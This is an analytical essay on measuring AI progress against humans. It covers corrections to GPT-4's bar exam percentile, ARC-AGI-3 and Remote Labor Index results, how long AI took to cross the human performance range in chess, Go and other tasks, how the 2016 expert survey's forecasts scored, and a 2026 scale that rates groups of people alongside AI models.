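AI Impacts' entry on GPT-4's "human-level performance" in exams has no footnote of its own, so the first step is to find the source. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, and ranked in the top 10% of test-takers. The list omits a bad result from the same report, which puts GPT-4 between the 6th and 12th percentiles on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school students.

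The 90th percentile figure seems to come from comparing GPT-4's score with those of people who took the Illinois bar exam in February. Most of them had failed in July and were retaking it, so they were a weak comparison group. Martínez estimated where the same score would fall in other groups in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024).

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
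|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last figure for the whole exam can be calculated from the one above it. Martínez estimated that 31% of first-time test takers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. Among those who pass, the share scoring below GPT-4 is (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45%. His abstract gives 48%, but in his table that figure is for a score of 300, so 45% fits GPT-4 better.

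Martínez also checked the score itself and reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, with 75.6% of answers right against the original 75.7%. GPT-4's multiple-choice score depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% right with a bare request and 79.5% with worked examples. The essay score is less reliable because the graders were lawyers without training in marking this exam, and they compared GPT-4's essays with sample good answers instead of using the official marking guide.

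AI Impacts' wording is still accurate after these corrections, because it is only "human-level" and includes no percentile. GPT-4 passed and scored about ten points above the average first-timer. But half of the 400 points are for essays, so generous essay marking could account for the whole lead. A careful editor would write that GPT-4 scored about as well as a typical first-time candidate and did better on multiple-choice questions than on essays.

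The correction was available before AI Impacts last revised this text. Martínez posted a preprint on 18 May 2023, two months after GPT-4's launch. The journal version didn't appear until 30 March 2024, so someone who searched only journals in January 2024 would have missed the correction.

### What the January 2024 text misses

The list's last mathematics entry is AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 out of 30 geometry problems. By the launch of GPT-6 Astra in 2026, that was far behind the state of the art. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a set of advanced mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Open problems are unusual milestones because no human has solved them. A useful entry would specify how much of the solution came from the model.

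Newer benchmarks have human comparisons built in. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced one in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). People and AI systems play small puzzle games on a coloured grid and have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many moves they need, so an AI can't do well by trying everything. In March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

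About six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% in a setup that preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% in the same two setups, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

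The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies because they all use the same interface. The second setup is arguably a fairer comparison with humans, because people remember what they were thinking between moves. In the second setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline came from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize hadn't selected for skill at puzzles. For each level, the baseline was the median number of moves among players who finished, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. The result is good evidence that the model beats ordinary people at these games, but it doesn't show how the model would do against expert puzzle-solvers.

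A list entry that gave only "99.9%" or only "62.7%" would be misleading. OpenAI's launch announcement led with the higher figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch, so even a very recent result is worth checking for corrections.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported in *Remote Labor Index* that the best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

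That is very fast progress, but the threshold for human-level performance on this index is unclear. Requiring 100% would be too strict, because a second professional wouldn't match the first on every project either. The right comparison is the score other professionals would get, which is unknown. Anthropic's table also lists GPT-6 Astra at about 21%, even though it had outperformed the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3.

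## Using the dates to measure and forecast progress

### Counting the entries by year

The quickest way to measure progress from the capabilities list is to count its entries by year. Of the 49 entries on AI Impacts' page, 39 include a year.

| Year | 2014 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 6 | 1 |

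The number of entries per year isn't a believable measure of AI progress, since it would mean that progress sped up more than sevenfold in 2022 and then slowed by more than half in 2023, the year of GPT-4. Five of the ten undated entries are about GPT-4, but adding them to 2023 only brings that year up to 11. The drop is steeper among entries that compare AI with people, from seven in 2022 to at most one in 2023 (GPT-4's exam results).

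The 2022 peak probably reflects when the staff wrote the page. They were compiling it in late 2022, so the newest systems they knew about came from that year, and older systems tend to be dropped from a page about the state of the art. They added some 2023 systems later, but nothing in the count suggests that they repeated the whole search. Wrong years matter less, since moving AlphaFold 2 to 2020 and MuZero to 2019 still leaves 14 entries in 2022.

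Even a perfectly dated list of successes couldn't be used to calculate a success rate, because it leaves out the failures. For example, it would show the same 15 successes in a year whether laboratories had tried 20 tasks or 2,000.

*Toward Better AI Milestones*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, describes problems with relying on the date an AI first does something. The AI may succeed by a fluke or because the task was loosely defined. A program called Racter published a book in 1984, but people read it only because a computer had written it. Measuring AI on real work avoids this problem, but the work changes as AI improves. Suppose the measure is the share of open requests on public software projects that AI could handle. Once AI can handle the easy ones, people use it to clear them, so the share among those left stays near zero however good AI gets.

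### Crossing times

The range pages avoid some of these problems by following one task through time.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Crossing time | Time before beginner level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years | about 0 |
| Draughts | about 1956, before 1961 | 1994 | about 38 years, more than 33 | about 4 years, under 10 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years | under 19 years |
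| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | "~21" years on the page, 20 by its dates | about 0 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years | more than 14 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | no date; just below expert level in 1996 | 2016 | "around ten years" on the page, 20 by its dates | no figure |

The last row doesn't really belong with the others. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) covers programs that detect the disease in photographs of the back of the eye. Fourteen eye doctors averaged 82% sensitivity (the share of diseased cases caught) and 95% specificity (the share of healthy cases cleared). The first program, in 1996, had 88.4% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity, so it caught more disease than the doctors but raised more false alarms. In late 2016, a Google program reached 97.5% and 93.4%, about level with the eight doctors in the same study.

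So programs took twenty years to cover the last stretch below expert level, and there is no beginner's performance to use as a starting point. Progress over that time wasn't steady. A 2007 program had 86% sensitivity and 77% specificity, both lower than the 1996 program's, although the studies used different photographs.

The table seems to show acceleration, since the later AI reached beginner level at a task, the faster it got to the top. Part of this pattern comes from which tasks could be included. AI Impacts wrote most of these pages in 2020 and could only give a crossing time for a task that AI had finished crossing. If AI reached beginner level at a task in 2012, the crossing time couldn't be more than eight years, and if AI still hadn't reached the top by 2020, the task would have no row. The maximum was 22 years for StarCraft and about 33 for Go, if beginner level in Go came just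 before 1987. Both actual crossing times are within about three years of the maximum.

### How wide is the human range?

AI Impacts collected these histories because of a dispute about how suddenly AI might overtake people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that the gap in intelligence between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and the village idiot. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used a similar picture. The argument is that human brains are nearly identical to each other but very different from a mouse's. If the effort needed to build a mind is proportional to these differences, most of it comes before AI reaches the human range, and AI could pass through that range very quickly.

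Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives an extreme example in which AI reaches the level of a chimp in 2030, an average person on 1 January 2040, and Einstein the next day. The speed matters for safety because the width of the human range determines how long people would have between AI that is economically important and AI that is an existential danger, as the forum post *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* points out.

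AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* disputes the inference that human intelligence must span a narrow range because human brains are similar. Runners' bodies all have nearly the same design, yet the fastest can run a mile in about a quarter of the time a mediocre runner needs. Harmful mutations could produce a similar spread in thinking ability. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. AI Impacts accepts that a wide range among people doesn't prove that AI will need a long time to cross it.

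The histories are the main remaining evidence, and for board games they clearly support AI Impacts' view. Chess programs reached beginner level almost as soon as they could play a full game, then took four to five decades to surpass the best human player, depending on whether Deep Blue's 1997 win counts. ImageNet is the only task in the table that fits Yudkowsky's view, with more than 14 years below the human range and three inside it.

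There are several reasons not to apply the board-game figures to AI in general.

Much of the distance between a beginner and a champion comes from practice. Yudkowsky's argument is about differences between brains, so a fairer test would compare people who have all trained hard. In chess, machines gained 2,102 Elo points in 49 years, or about 43 a year. AI Impacts quotes a rating of about 2200 for professional level, which is 651 points below Kasparov's. At that average rate, a program would take about 15 years to cover the gap, which is much less than 49 years but far longer than a day.

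The pace of progress also depends on the method a program uses. A commenter on Slate Star Codex pointed out that old chess programs worked mainly by checking long sequences of moves. If a player has about b choices at each turn, looking d turns ahead means checking roughly b^d positions, so a computer that can check N positions sees about log N / log b turns ahead. When N doubles every couple of years, d rises by the same small amount each time. The slow, steady climb in chess may therefore be due more to this way of searching than to how widely human ability varies.

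A change of method can speed up progress abruptly, as it did in Go. As of September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. DeepMind also put far more computing and staff into Go than earlier programmers had, so thirty years of mostly small projects are a poor guide to how long a well-funded effort would take.

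Six tasks is also a very small sample, and not a random one. When Scott Alexander, who wrote the Slate Star Codex post, asked why brute-force computing and human intuition so often came out about equal, another commenter answered that people only hold contests where the two are close. There is no human-versus-computer championship in filling out spreadsheets, for example. Tasks where AI passed the human range very quickly, like long multiplication, rarely appear in a history of human-level milestones.

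Finally, every program in the table was narrow. AI Impacts notes that general intelligence may behave differently, and that the histories it compiled would be less informative if AI started improving itself. Forecasts of a fast crossing now tend to rely on that possibility more than on arguments about brains. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) puts the median time from an AI that outdoes the best company programmer to artificial superintelligence at about one year, with wide error margins. The history of chess can't be used to test this forecast, because chess programs didn't write their successors.

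General models may also not reach human level at any single moment. Alexander's example was self-driving cars, which had faster reflexes than any human driver but coped badly with ice or animals on the road. The average of these abilities can stay in the human range for years while almost none of them is individually at human level. It surprised him that the average falls in that range so often, and I think the commenter's point about selection partly explains this.

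The one-day version looks wrong on the record so far. Yudkowsky later conceded that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. The range pages have no data on how long the last part takes once AI does much of the research.

### Scoring forecasts against milestones

Milestone dates can also test forecasters, which avoids the missing-failures problem if somebody writes down the tasks beforehand. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* listed 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing good Python code and winning at StarCraft. It asked machine learning researchers how many years it would be until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

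In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) counted a task as feasible only if an AI had publicly done it within a year of the forecast date, because outsiders can't easily see what a laboratory could do but hasn't tried. He was writing in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, so to allow for that year he scored the experts' forecasts for five and a half years after it. The rule is conservative because it misses anything that laboratories kept private or didn't bother with.

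By his count, AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and the experts' probabilities implied about nine. He measured accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability given − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the task happened and 0 if it didn't

A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. The experts got 0.21. Levermore found that stretching all their dates by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and shortening them by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. He concluded that the experts had done fairly well.

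The experts forecast the total number of successes well, but their score is little evidence that they knew which tasks AI would achieve. Someone who expected nine successes but had no idea which, and so gave every task a probability of 9/32 (28%), would have scored 0.216, slightly worse than the experts' 0.2125 before rounding. Levermore compared the experts' score with the result of shuffling their forecasts among the tasks at random, which was 0.31. That is easier to beat than a flat guess, because shuffling leaves some confident forecasts attached to the wrong tasks.

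The mistakes have a pattern. Six tasks happened although Levermore's method gave them only a 10% chance:

- generating video from a photograph
- transcribing speech as well as people
- writing good Python code
- answering open-ended questions
- answering questions that have no settled answer
- explaining its own play in a game

Most of these involve language or code. AI didn't achieve four tasks that the experts had given a 50% chance, three involving different kinds of video game and one involving laundry. So the experts overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated progress in language models.

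The score also depends on single verdicts. Levermore first published a score of 0.19, then changed his verdicts on two tasks, StarCraft and explaining game play. The whole change in the score comes from explaining game play, because the StarCraft forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 under either verdict. His StarCraft verdict is stricter than the capabilities list might suggest, which has AlphaStar at Grandmaster level in 2019.

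The forecasts also depended on how the question was phrased. When researchers were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that AI could write a top-forty song, the median answer was ten. When they were asked for the chance of this within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%. Errors in the forecasts may therefore come partly from how people turn vague expectations into numbers.

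A better test is due in 2027, because fifteen of the 32 tasks had a median forecast of exactly ten years, which Levermore's one-year allowance extends to eleven. One of the longest forecasts, the experts' 50 years for devising and proving theorems good enough for top journals, already looks too long. Ten years later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems, though people had posed them.

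AI Impacts ran the survey again in October 2023 with 39 tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the researchers expected AI to do several of them by 2028, including building a website without help and making a song in the style of a popular artist. On a loose reading, AI did both early. Suno was making songs with lyrics from written descriptions in 2023, and coding agents could build working websites by 2025. A stricter test would require the song to fool the artist's fans and the website to handle payments without a mistake.

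These two tasks can't show that the 2023 forecasts were too cautious overall. Until a forecast date passes, we can see whether a task was achieved early but not whether it will be late. Stronger evidence of caution comes from AI Impacts' finding that the expected dates for human-level performance moved one to five decades earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were only fourteen months apart. The 2023 group gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. After such a large shift in so short a time, the group probably shouldn't have much confidence in the new date either.

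### Putting people on the same scale as AI models

The range pages need a separate history for each task. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried something broader in 2026 by placing groups of people on a scale that researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind had designed for AI models. The scale works much like Elo ratings, with benchmarks as the opponents. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the expected score is roughly

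score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets about half the points. Fitting all the scores together makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests.

The Policy Lab entered groups of people as if they were models, using human scores from published papers.

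| Group | Capability | When the best AI passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | not yet in the data |
| Top performers | 4.53 | forecast for October 2027 |

GPT-5 was the strongest model in the data, at 2.81. The forecast extends the leading models' trend in a straight line and has a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. As a rough check, the gap between average people and domain experts is 1.99 points, the same as the gap between domain experts and top performers. AI closed the first gap in about two and a half years, so at the same pace it would close the second by late 2027, about five years after it matched average people.

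That is a much faster crossing than in any of the games, but the human ratings are uncertain because most groups have only two to four scores. The top performers have two scores, both 90%, one from a leading player of a game about guessing where photographs were taken and one from a mathematician with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI models had passed 90% on the mathematics test by 2024, so the high rating for top performers probably comes mostly from the geography game. The forecast interval is far too narrow if it leaves out this uncertainty.

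The scores for skilled generalists have a different flaw. People who had doctorates or were working towards them scored 21.9% on a set of hard science questions outside their own fields, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The test's makers kept these questions partly because non-experts got them wrong, so the score understates what such people can do.

The order of the groups also depends on which tests are included. The Policy Lab left out 8 of 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense. With those included, average people ranked above domain experts. Common-sense questions were hard for AI, so the method rated them as difficult and gave people high scores for doing well on them. Average people had also not been given the hardest science tests. The crossing dates therefore apply only to technical and scientific questions.

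A reader objected that the claims couldn't be true in any ordinary sense, because average people, generalists and experts are all still employable. The Policy Lab replied that real experts had taken these tests in limited time and had done worse than the leading models. It agreed that this doesn't mean a model can replace the experts, since jobs involve ambiguity, other people and long stretches of work, which the tests leave out.

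I think the reader is right about the labels and the Policy Lab is right about the measurements. In 2025, the year AI passed "domain experts" on this scale, AI agents still failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Passing experts on a test was therefore a poor guide to what AI could do at work that year, though scores on the index rose steeply over the following year.
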